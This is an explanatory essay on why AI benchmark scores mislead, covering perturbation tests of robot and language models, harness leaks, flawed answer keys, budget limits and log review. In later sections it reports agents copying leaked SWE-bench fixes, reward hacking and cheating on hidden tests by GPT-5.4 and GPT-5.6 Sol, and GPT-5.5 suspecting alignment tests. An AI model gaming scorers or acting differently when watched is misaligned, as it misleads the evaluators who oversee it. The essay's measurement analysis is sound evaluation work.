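The researchers retested three models that score over 90% on the standard test, with 50 attempts per task. They changed the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the background. When they moved the objects, success fell to nearly zero. The best result they report after such a move was 38%, for pi0.5 on one group of tasks where the other two models scored 0. The arm tended to reach for where the object had been during training. It made the same grasping motion when the researchers removed the object, and it followed nearly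 the same path when they replaced the instruction with "xxx".

This is strong evidence that the models had memorised movements, and it supports calling the 90% scores inflated. If the new positions had only been harder to reach, the arm would have gone to the right place and fumbled. The near-zero scores on changed tasks are weaker evidence about the effect of test conditions, because changing the goal creates a new test item.

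*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change to the test conditions. Scores on the standard test ranged from 76.5% to 97.6%. Moving the camera lowered scores by 62 points on average, and changing the robot arm's starting pose lowered them by 60. The effect of moving the camera varied widely between models: UniVLA fell from 95.2% to 4.3%, while another model lost only 19 points.

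Rewording the instructions lowered success rates less, by about 25 points on average and only 16 for the model OpenVLA-OFT. To check whether OpenVLA-OFT's small drop reflected a good understanding of language, Fei and colleagues gave the model a blank instruction. On one group of tasks, its success rate hardly changed. When the instruction named a different target object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to reach for the original object. A small drop in a perturbation test can therefore mean that the system wasn't using the changed input. Evaluators need a control in which the change should alter the behaviour, such as naming a new target.

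Newer models have lost less. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that scores 96.75% on standard LIBERO and 80.03% across the 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus, a drop of about 17 points. The model had no extra training on the variants.

In the most systematic experiment, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance, including blurred images, noisy position readings and delayed commands. It applied each disturbance at three strengths, with five random seeds for each of the 40 tasks, for a total of 13,200 disturbed runs and 200 clean runs per model. Success rates ranged from 79% to 97% in clean runs and from 40% to 63% in disturbed runs.

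The models' ranking also changed. Without disturbances, AVA-VLA scored 95% and CogACT 94%, a difference that chance could easily explain with 200 runs. With disturbances, CogACT led by 58.3% to 49.7%. One of the 22 disturbances, adding competing text to the instruction, cut AVA-VLA's success rate nearly to zero even in its mildest form, while CogACT kept more than half of its success rate. Without that disturbance, CogACT's lead would have been about six points instead of nine.

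That dependence makes the averages hard to interpret. The 22 disturbances are not a random sample of conditions in real kitchens or warehouses. Ten concern vision and two concern the environment, so vision counts five times as much as the environment in the overall score. A drop of 34 to 45 points shows that these models are fragile, but it does not measure how much their clean scores overstate success in any particular workplace. To measure that, an evaluator would need to know how often each disturbance occurs there and how strong it is.

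### Reworded and renumbered mathematics

The best-known experiment of this kind on language models is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2025. They turned 100 school maths problems from the public benchmark GSM8K into templates and used each template to generate 50 variants with new names and numbers. All 25 models they tested did worse on the variants, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning abilities.

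*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of the models, all open-weight. Its analysis allowed each template its own difficulty and estimated uncertainty by resampling whole templates, because 50 variants of one problem provide less information than 50 independent problems. In this analysis, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

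They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, which made the arithmetic harder. After they adjusted for number size, the change was no longer significant in 4 of the 8. In 5 of the 8, it was also no longer significant under any of the four alternative prompts they tried.

This weakens the original conclusion, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 templates, a real drop of two or three points would often not be statistically significant. The models were also small and are now old. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports that a more recent model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost 1.3 points on variants of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems when it reasoned in ordinary text. So new names and numbers now seem to make little difference in school maths.

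In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used harsher changes on harder problems. They disguised questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. For example, they reversed the letters of every word, wove two problems together, or wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt always explained how to undo the disguise. Eight models attempted every version, with 8 or 16 tries per problem.

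GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, but two of the open models lost about 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer, possibly because safety filters treated the scrambled text as an attack. The model has to decode the text before it can start, and an answer that ran past the length limit counted as a failure, so Golikov and colleagues' claim that their disguises leave the difficulty unchanged is true only of the mathematics. The open models' losses therefore reflect both weak decoding and weak reasoning, and they come from formats, such as zigzag text, that people don't use to ask questions. The small losses are more useful, because if GPT-5.4 drops only 3% when its questions are scrambled, ordinary rewording probably lowers its score very little on problems like these.

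### Repeating and disturbing agent runs

An agent takes many steps, and an early misreading can make later steps go wrong, so test conditions have more chances to affect the result. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. From tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark, they used only the 26 of 50 airline tasks that had no known errors.

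Each agent attempted every task five times. Rabanser and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero for models whose providers allowed it, so most of the variation in those models' results came from details of the computation, such as how many other users' requests the server was handling. They measured consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of the five attempts that succeeded, and averaged this over tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task gets 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0.

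Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the results, with consistency between 0.55 and 0.87. (An earlier version of the study gave lower figures because a mistake in the formula scored every task with mixed results as zero.) These values can be converted into the run term *R*, since *p*(1 − *p*) = (1 − consistency)/4. The run-to-run standard deviation on a typical task is therefore about 18 to 34 points. Over 165 questions with one run each, this variation alone adds 1.4 to 2.6 points to the standard error.

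High consistency alone doesn't make an agent good. The agent with the lowest accuracy in the tracker, 16.7%, has a consistency of 0.80, largely because it fails the same tasks every time. But as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out, two agents with the same accuracy can need very different treatment. If an agent always fails the same tasks, its owner can find and fix the failures or keep the agent away from those tasks, but neither is possible when the failures change from run to run.

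Rabanser and colleagues then had a language model rewrite each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. The agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy, averaged over the two benchmarks. Most agents lost less accuracy when the researchers changed the format of dates, field names and tool responses, or when they simulated faults in the tools.

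Two details of the method affect how far these results can be trusted. The fault test seems milder than it sounds. It triggers a fault in 20% of tool calls, but the published code retries each failed call up to three times, with successive success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 2% of calls end in an error that reaches the agent, which may be why nearly every model did well. The rewritten instructions also vary in difficulty. One published example originally asked about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but the rewritten version asks about Paris, which removes a step. Other rewrites may have lost a detail that the agent needed.

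Averages can also hide rare failures. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on extracting trade records from a simulated data service, with a random seed determining which faults occurred. GPT-4o ranked fifth by mean score but scored zero on its worst seed, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787 out of 1. Someone who needs a data import to work every night would care more about the worst score than the mean.

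### Prompt sensitivity or crude scoring?

Sceptics argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how the scorer reads answers. Długosz and colleagues cite experiments in which changing only the letter case or a separator drastically altered models' output, and note that benchmarks often require a strict answer format. Their own scorer looks for the phrase "The final answer is" and, if it is missing, takes the last number in the response. Suppose a model gets 80% of problems right with either of two prompts, but with one of them it omits that phrase from a tenth of its correct answers and ends them with a remark containing another number. Its score with that prompt would be 72%, and the eight-point difference would come entirely from how the scorer read the answers.

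Some of the results above fit this explanation. When Długosz and colleagues reworded the worked examples in the prompt, one model, Llama 3 8B, became much less accurate and returned many empty answers. Most of Claude's losses on the disguised problems were refusals. The effect may be small for a modern reasoning model on a multiple-choice test, even with different answer formats. In the Epoch AI runs on GPQA-Diamond, changing the prompt made no clear difference.

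The robot experiments are the best evidence that prompt sensitivity can be real and very large, at least in robot models. LIBERO has no written answer to misread, because its simulator checks whether the object ended up in the right place. Competing text in the instruction still cut the scores of two of the seven models in LIBERO-MOR almost to zero.

The evidence from language-model agents is less clear. On Tau-bench, which scores agents by comparing the final state of a database with the correct one, most leading models lost little accuracy when the instructions changed. Several models lost much more on GAIA, which requires an exact match with a short answer, apart from minor formatting. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to GAIA's open-ended tasks, where a slight misreading can lead to an entirely different web search. Stricter answer matching would produce the same pattern,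 and comparing these two benchmarks is not enough to distinguish the explanations.

An evaluator can check this with little extra work by keeping the models' full outputs and marking them again with a more tolerant scorer. If the gap between prompts closes, the scorer caused it. The gap may still matter to a customer whose software would reject the same answers.

### Mixed models

The variance formula needs estimates of its four components. Mixed models, the kind of analysis that Długosz and colleagues used, can supply them. Keller and colleagues recommend them in NIST AI 800-3. In their simplest form, the chance *p* that a model answers a question correctly follows the equation

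log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

where *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0, and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The analysis treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution and estimates its width along with the abilities. Averaging *p* over the whole distribution then gives generalised accuracy.

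Keller and colleagues applied this to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The estimates of generalised accuracy were close to the plain averages but had narrower margins of error. They also found that the usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √*n*, gives margins that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes variation between items that stay fixed. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions had the highest estimated difficulty for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to these estimates.

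The models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. According to NIST, results varied more from question to question on the table problems and more between attempts at the same question on the logic problems. With one attempt per question, equally long tests of the two tasks would have the same standard error, because the average determines the total variance of pass/fail results. Repeating each question would reduce that error more for the logic problems. Reducing it for the table problems would mainly require more questions.

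This decomposition has terms for differences between questions and between attempts, but none for prompts or settings. A margin of error calculated from it can therefore be narrow and still leave out the 4-point prompt error in the example above. Princeton University quotes a NIST draft on testing practice, which warns that prompt format and environment may introduce "random or systematic variations" that the analysis does not cover. An evaluator can add terms for the prompt and for its interaction with the question, but only if the test used several prompts, because the variance between prompts cannot be estimated from just one.

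### Choosing the number of conditions

A small pilot can provide an estimate of *C*. Suppose an evaluator runs 200 items once under each of ten prompts, and the ten scores have a variance of 22. With the values used earlier, noise from the interaction and from individual runs accounts for (400 + 784)/200, or about 6, of that variance. The remaining 16 is the estimate of *C*, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 4 points. With ten prompts, this standard deviation is accurate only to within about 25% either way, so it makes sense to plan for a somewhat larger value. A pilot with three prompts would be too imprecise to be of much use.

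Suppose the target is a standard error of 2 points, so the total variance must be at most 4. With 500 items, the item term is 1.8, which leaves 2.2 for everything else. If each item runs once under every prompt, the other terms add up to about 18.4/*c*, so the test needs at least nine prompts. With 200 items, the item term alone is 4.5, so no number of prompts would be enough.

Tests of agents and robots have more kinds of condition to vary, such as tool formats, starting states and camera positions. Testing every combination soon takes too many runs, but an evaluator can draw a new random combination for each run, as in the cheaper design with 16 prompts. The average then covers all of the conditions without extra runs. To find out which condition caused a drop, the evaluator still has to change one at a time, as Chen and colleagues did.

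Claims about rare failures require testing more conditions than claims about averages. If one condition in ten makes a system fail, an evaluator must sample 29 conditions to have a 95% chance of including at least one that causes failure. If one in twenty does, the evaluator must sample 59. For a claim that a model *cannot* do something dangerous, an average over prompts would understate the risk, because a malicious user needs only one prompt that works. The evaluator should look for the most effective prompt and score it on new test items.

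None of these calculations helps if all the test conditions come from too narrow a range. LIBERO's 50 attempts per task would satisfy most of them, but the starting positions were all so close to those in training that the test did not reveal a near-total failure at positions a short distance away. The conditions need to cover the full range that the claim covers, and they should include some that the developer could not use for training or tuning.

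## What goes wrong when a harness is left unchanged

A benchmark with good items and varied conditions can still become less accurate over time if its harness stays the same while models change. Developers train new models on the same tools that the harness uses, and evaluators keep running copies that lack fixes for known leaks. Both usually make scores too high. Limits on time and text that suited older models usually make newer models' scores too low. Errors left in the answer key can make scores too high or too low.

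### Practice with the test's own tools

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Like a benchmark, this requires a task, an environment and an automatic scorer. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that leading evaluation platforms such as Harbor are also used as training platforms. Even if the test items stay secret, the training tasks may closely resemble them.

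A model trained this way gets better at fixing bugs, but it also learns the input format of one editing tool and which message ends an attempt. If the benchmark uses the same tools, the score reflects both skills. A customer with different tools benefits only from the better bug fixing.

The effect can also work against a model. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects faults that researchers found by reading records of agents' runs. One is that a developer's training of its model can reduce the model's performance with open-source scaffolds. An old open-source scaffold may therefore underestimate a model trained with other tools, and two equally good models may get different scores in the same harness because only one was trained on something similar.

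The size of this effect is hard to estimate. Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost ten points higher with Claude Code than with a standardised scaffold, but Claude Code may simply have better tools. A cleaner experiment would change the tools' names and formats but not what they do, and give the model a page of instructions for the new versions. Rabanser and colleagues came close to this when they tested format changes. These lowered most agents' accuracy less than reworded instructions did, which suggests that the effect is modest for the kinds of tasks they tested.

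OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of OpenAI's models through Codex, the company's coding agent, because users are likely to rely on it. This is sensible when the evaluation is meant to support a claim about the product. The playbook also suggests using the open-source version of Codex as a shared harness for comparing different companies' models. This may favour OpenAI's models, which have probably had more training with it.

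### A leak that outlived its repair

SWE-bench's test machines contain each project's version history, and the maintainers had written code to hide everything after the task's starting point. That code missed some entries, so an agent could find the real fix and copy it. In 2025 researchers found agents doing this. The maintainers said that only recent models had used the loophole, in a tiny fraction of runs, although the first search for cases was quick. They released corrected images (frozen copies of the test machine's files and software).

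Correcting a test image doesn't fix evaluations that still use the old one. In January 2026, the IQuest-Coder-V1 family of coding models appeared with a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the developer had used outdated images that let the model access later entries in the version history. The developer repeated the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%, which also appears in IQuestLab's official description of the models, *IQuest-Coder-V1*.

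The difference is 26 of the 500 items, though some of it may be ordinary variation between runs. The model may have looked up many more than 26 fixes, because it could have solved some of the items without them. If it looked up fixes equally often on easy and hard items, and copying always worked, it would have needed about 110 lookups to gain 26 items. If it looked them up only when stuck, the number would be closer to 26.

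Outside readers found the cause quickly because IQuestLab had published the complete records of its runs. If it had also stated which version of the images it used, readers could have spotted the problem without opening the records.

Even when later history is deleted, an agent with internet access can find the fix for a bug in a public project online. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built a stricter harness that replaces the whole version history with a single entry before the agent starts and restores the history only for scoring. The harness also blocks internet access, except to approved sites that supply software packages. Cursor reran SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual with this harness and reports a growing gap between the standard and strict scores.

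Inflation probably explains only part of that gap. Programmers often read a project's history to find out why code exists, and they look things up online. The strict harness also blocks these legitimate uses, so its scores may be somewhat too low. Cursor therefore prefers tests built from private code, where the agent can keep its usual tools because there is no public fix to find.

### Answer keys that stay wrong

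Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found 82 flawed items, which is 16.4% of the benchmark even if all the items it didn't audit are sound. Suppose a model solves a share *a* of the sound items and none of the flawed ones. The share of its failures that are due to flawed items is then

0.164 / (0.164 + 0.836 × (1 − *a*))

If about one in six benchmark items is broken, every model will fail those items. They will account for about 20% of the failures of a model that solves 20% of the sound items, but about 80% of the failures of a model that solves 95% of them. An evaluator who studies failures will therefore learn mostly about the model in the first case and mostly about the benchmark in the second.

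OpenAI began its audit after the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It wanted to know whether the models or the items were causing the slowdown. It selected the 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. In 35.5% of these items, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as the function name in the pylint example. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. In one such item, from the mathematics library sympy, the original code change fixed three problems with the same function, but the task describes only one. Models that correctly fixed that problem still failed the tests for the other two.

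A model that has memorized the original fix can pass a flawed item of this kind, while one that works only from the description is likely to fail it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points on the 500-item benchmark, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months. The model may have solved some of them by guessing well, but a gain of a few points on this benchmark was clearly no longer reliable evidence of progress.

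On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and it recommended that other developers do the same. Epoch AI had earlier described the benchmark's error rate as "relatively low", but it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, although the items have not changed.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice a few months later after auditing it too. OpenAI reports that the best models' scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score about 70%. In that case, the leading model must have got at least ten points from broken tasks, either because the tests accepted incomplete work or because the model somehow met requirements missing from the task description.

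Mathematics benchmarks can also contain errors, even though their problems have definite answers. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of problems. The error rate was about 43% in the three easier tiers and 38% in Tier 4, the hardest. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338 in the version released on 12 June. Only 12 of those are public, so few outsiders could have found the errors.

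Scores rose across the board after FrontierMath's errors were fixed, while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch's summary in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. We would expect this if the errors mostly made right answers count as wrong. If no model can score on 42% of the problems, a true lead of 20 points shrinks to less than 12, but the order doesn't change. The errors also capped scores. A model that answered all 50 Tier 4 problems correctly would have scored about 62%, because 19 of them had errors. On the corrected Tier 4, Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

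FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified both had too many flawed items. Few people had seen FrontierMath's problems, so the errors lowered every model's score fairly evenly, and correcting them was enough. Correcting the SWE-bench Verified tests would have made the flawed items fair only to a model that had never seen them, because their solutions were public and the models had already memorized them.

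### Limits that suited older models

A harness has to stop an agent at some point, usually by limiting tokens, steps, time or money. Evaluators tend to set these limits where current models stop making progress. A newer model may still be making progress when it reaches the same limit, and the harness then records a failure.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured how an agent's token budget affects its performance on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the agent tries to break into over many steps. According to OpenAI's playbook, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. With a 59% gain, an agent that completed 10 steps of an attack on the smaller budget would complete about 16 on the larger one.

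Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which agents' performance on cybersecurity tasks rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens. In that case

score ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(budget)

and every tenfold increase in the budget adds the same number of points, *b*. A harness that stays at 10 million tokens gives scores *b* points lower than one that allows 100 million. If newer models make better use of extra tokens, *b* is larger for them, so the old limit hides more of their ability and makes them look closer to the older models than they are. The line can't continue forever, because no score can exceed 100%, but while it does, the score describes performance at one budget and is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

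Missing tools have a similar effect. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, and a long task may exceed that limit. Newer scaffolds use compaction, which shortens the record of earlier work and keeps the parts that still matter. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges with compaction than without it, so testing it without compaction would underestimate its ability on long tasks. In some of the studies Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, tool-use errors accounted for at least half of the failed tasks, and adding a missing tool often improved performance by over 10%.

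Spending limits can make an agent fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, at a cost of about $1,000. Developing the app cost $25, and the agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had finished its review. With a $100 limit, the same agent would have received a failing score even though it could publish an app.

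Evaluators can't raise every limit indefinitely, and they often need limits that reflect what a real user would spend. When an agent can try repeatedly, OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of a success, which is *c*/*p* if each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. An attack that works 5% of the time at $20 per attempt costs $400 per success on average, which may be cheap for a criminal even though a 5% score looks reassuring.

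A larger budget also gives an agent more time to find leaks and weaknesses in the scorer. Evaluators who raise an old limit without checking the new successes may replace a score that was too low with one that is too high.

### Agents that do nothing or guess

The easiest way to audit a harness is to run an agent that can't do any of the tasks. It should score zero, or no better than chance, and any points above that come from flaws in the harness.

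Suppose that in 15 of the 50 tasks in a benchmark like tau-bench, which checks the final state of a database, the customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid. The database should stay unchanged in those 15 tasks, so an agent that immediately ends every conversation passes them and scores 30%. A model that scores 60% and passes the same 15 tasks has solved only 15 of the 35 tasks that required a change, or 43%.

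On SWE-bench, an agent that does nothing should always fail, because every task includes tests that fail on the original code. A more useful check is to run an agent that makes the smallest change likely to pass a poorly written test. This would help find the tasks in SWE-bench Pro where incomplete work passes the tests.

Guessing by agents matters most on multiple-choice tests. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance *g* of guessing right, a score of *s* means it knows a share (*s* − *g*)/(1 − *g*) of the answers. With four options per question, a score of 80% means it knows about 73% of the answers. The formula is only approximate, because a model can often rule out one or two options. In an example from Kapoor and colleagues, always guessing on medical questions raises a model's score, but doing the same when advising a doctor would harm patients.

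Fei and colleagues did an audit of this kind when they gave a robot arm a blank instruction. An agent that hasn't been told what to do should fail.

The opposite control is to submit the known correct solution, which should always pass. If it fails, the task is broken or the test machine lacks something, and every model's score is too low. Epoch AI uses only the 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it has validated on its own machines. Both controls require few resources, so evaluators can repeat them whenever they update the software.

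### Reading the run logs

Evaluators have to read the logs to catch a weakness that only a capable agent would find, because a do-nothing agent can't reveal it. The logs record what the agent received, each action it took, what the environment returned and how the scorer graded the result.

Log reading has changed some well-known estimates. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

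*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* hours, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

After the runs, METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag possible shortcuts, and its staff look for more by hand. Several people review the flagged runs before changing any scores. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens.

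The first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, getting a good score by exploiting the task or the scorer instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI. If *k* is 1, the drop lowers the predicted success rate on 13-hour tasks from 50% to about 32%.

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

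| How METR counted the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

All three estimates use the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several long tasks, which most influence a strong model's estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and it already regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

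Counting the runs as failures seems the most sensible default, because the model didn't do the work. But it can make the estimate too low, since a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had been closed. The only way to find out is to close the shortcut and run the task again. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate of cheating also depends partly on the harness.

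Logs also reveal faults that make scores too low. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of leading agents on tau-bench's airline tasks, where another language model plays the customer. They measured the share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts, and concluded that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had hidden nearly 50% of the agents' performance on this measure. Requiring five successes magnifies the effect of small faults. If an ambiguous instruction makes an otherwise perfect agent misread it 40% of the time, the agent will pass all five attempts only about 8% of the time.

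They also list a scoring bug in METR's tasks that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They attribute a 17% underestimate in the CORE-Bench result described earlier to the overly strict scorer alone, so much of the rise from 42% to 95% must have come from the other changes.

Sometimes the logs change how a result should be interpreted but not the score. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, told GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which suggests that it wasn't underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of these runs, its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, versus 0% of the comparison runs. The model may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test, so its correct answers are weaker evidence than they first appear.

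Reviewers miss things when they read logs. Kapoor and colleagues note that the logs of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and that a review may not find everything important. Evaluators can estimate how many cheating runs they missed by having two reviewers work separately. If one finds 30 cheating runs, the other finds 20, and 15 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 15 = 40, so about 5 runs are on neither list. This assumes that the reviewers' chances of finding a given run are independent. If both tend to miss the same subtle cases, as two copies of one language model probably would, the true total is higher.

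### What an answer-key audit can miss

Answer-key audits usually start with the items that models fail, because those are the most likely to be wrong. All 138 items in the SWE-bench Verified audit, for example, had given o3 trouble. This approach efficiently finds tests that reject correct work, but it will miss most of the tests that accept incorrect work, because models pass those items.

The choice of which items to audit also affects the corrected score, because auditing only the failures can never lower it. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 items, and an audit of the 100 failures removes 40 bad items. The score rises from 80% to 87%. If 30 of the passes were undeserved, removing those items too would give 370 out of 430, or 86%. Removing only those 30 would give 79%.

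OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro for both kinds of fault. An automatic filter read the tasks, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Investigator agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. The largest disagreement was about tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for only 4.1%. So the automated audit, which is much cheaper to repeat, seems weakest at finding the faults that make scores too high. Both counts also leave out any broken tasks among the other 445, which nobody reviewed as closely.

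Reviewing a random sample of passed items also helps. If reviewers check 60 and find no undeserved passes, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of undeserved passes is below about 5%. They first need to decide what counts as a deserved pass. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would reject half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests. Maintainers also care about readability and style, so some of the rejected solutions may still fix the bug.

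Once an audit has identified the bad items, evaluators can compare a model's score on the full benchmark with its score on the sound items. Both scores should come from the same stored answers, so that random variation between runs doesn't affect the comparison. Rabanser and colleagues selected 26 of 50 airline tasks, which avoids the known errors but makes the score less precise because roughly half as many items remain. The sound items may also be easier or harder than repaired versions of the bad ones would be.

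Evaluators should also report the score on the flawed items. A model that works only from the description should do far worse on items whose tests require something the description leaves out than on the rest. By the earlier calculation, Claude Fable 5 passed at least 70% of the flawed items in SWE-bench Verified. If a model does nearly as well on flawed items as on sound ones, evaluators should check for memorised fixes or a leak that is still open before they attribute the score to skill.

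## Separating the model from the harness and updating the harness

An evaluator who repairs a harness or raises its limits has scores from before and after the change. Suppose model A scores 60% on the old harness and 70% on the new one, while a newer model, B, scores 58% and 74%.

| | Old harness | New harness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Model B | 58 | 74 | 66 |
| Mean | 59 | 72 | 65.5 |

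Model B trails model A by 2 points on the old harness and leads by 4 on the new one. But B's developer may run only B on the new harness and copy A's score from last year's leaderboard, which used the old one. The launch table would then use two correct scores, 74 and 60, to show a 14-point lead for B. A's developer could do the reverse and show a 12-point lead by comparing A's 70 on the new harness with B's 58 on the old one.

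### Model effects, harness effects and interaction

Statisticians split each score in such a grid into parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + random error

A model effect is the gap between a model's mean over all the harnesses and the overall mean. It is −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B. A harness effect is the same gap for a harness, −6.5 for the old one and +6.5 for the new one. These effects alone would put B at 72.5 on the new harness. B actually scores 74, and the extra 1.5 points are the interaction, which measures how well a particular model and harness suit each other. (Separating the interaction from random error takes repeated runs.)

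Of the false 14-point lead, 1 point comes from the models and 13 come from the harnesses. When both models run on the same harness, B's 1-point advantage becomes a 2-point deficit or a 4-point lead, depending on how the models interact with that harness, so which model is better depends on the harness used.

The model effect also depends on how much the harness leaves to the model. For each harness, Zhang and colleagues map whether the harness or the model decides when to retry a failed call, remove duplicate records or fetch the next page of results. If the harness always retries failed calls, the scores don't measure whether a model would have retried on its own.

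### The dispute over size

Most studies that measure these effects change only the scaffold, called the harness in these papers, and keep the tasks and scorer the same. Their results differ on how much the scaffold matters.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that on long tasks, with leading models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. Its experiment ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 with three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The simplest harness had no retries and never condensed the record of earlier work. The fullest one checked each step and could return to an earlier state. Changing the harness moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while the models differed by 2.5 to 5 points on the same harness. The variance of one model's scores across harnesses, averaged over models, was 7.8 times the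 variance across models on one harness, averaged over harnesses.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, reached the opposite conclusion in a much larger experiment. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each, with two scaffolds per model. One was Terminus-2, which works with any company's models, and the other was made by the model's developer. After they adjusted for each benchmark's difficulty, model effects spanned 45.1 points and scaffold effects 8.7, a ratio of 5.2. The disagreement is wider than it looks, because a ratio of 5.2 between ranges corresponds to roughly 27 between variances.

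The choice of models explains much of the difference. The first experiment used three models because they scored nearly the same on a coding leaderboard, so its model variance was bound to be small. Shi and colleagues' models ranged from the small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6.

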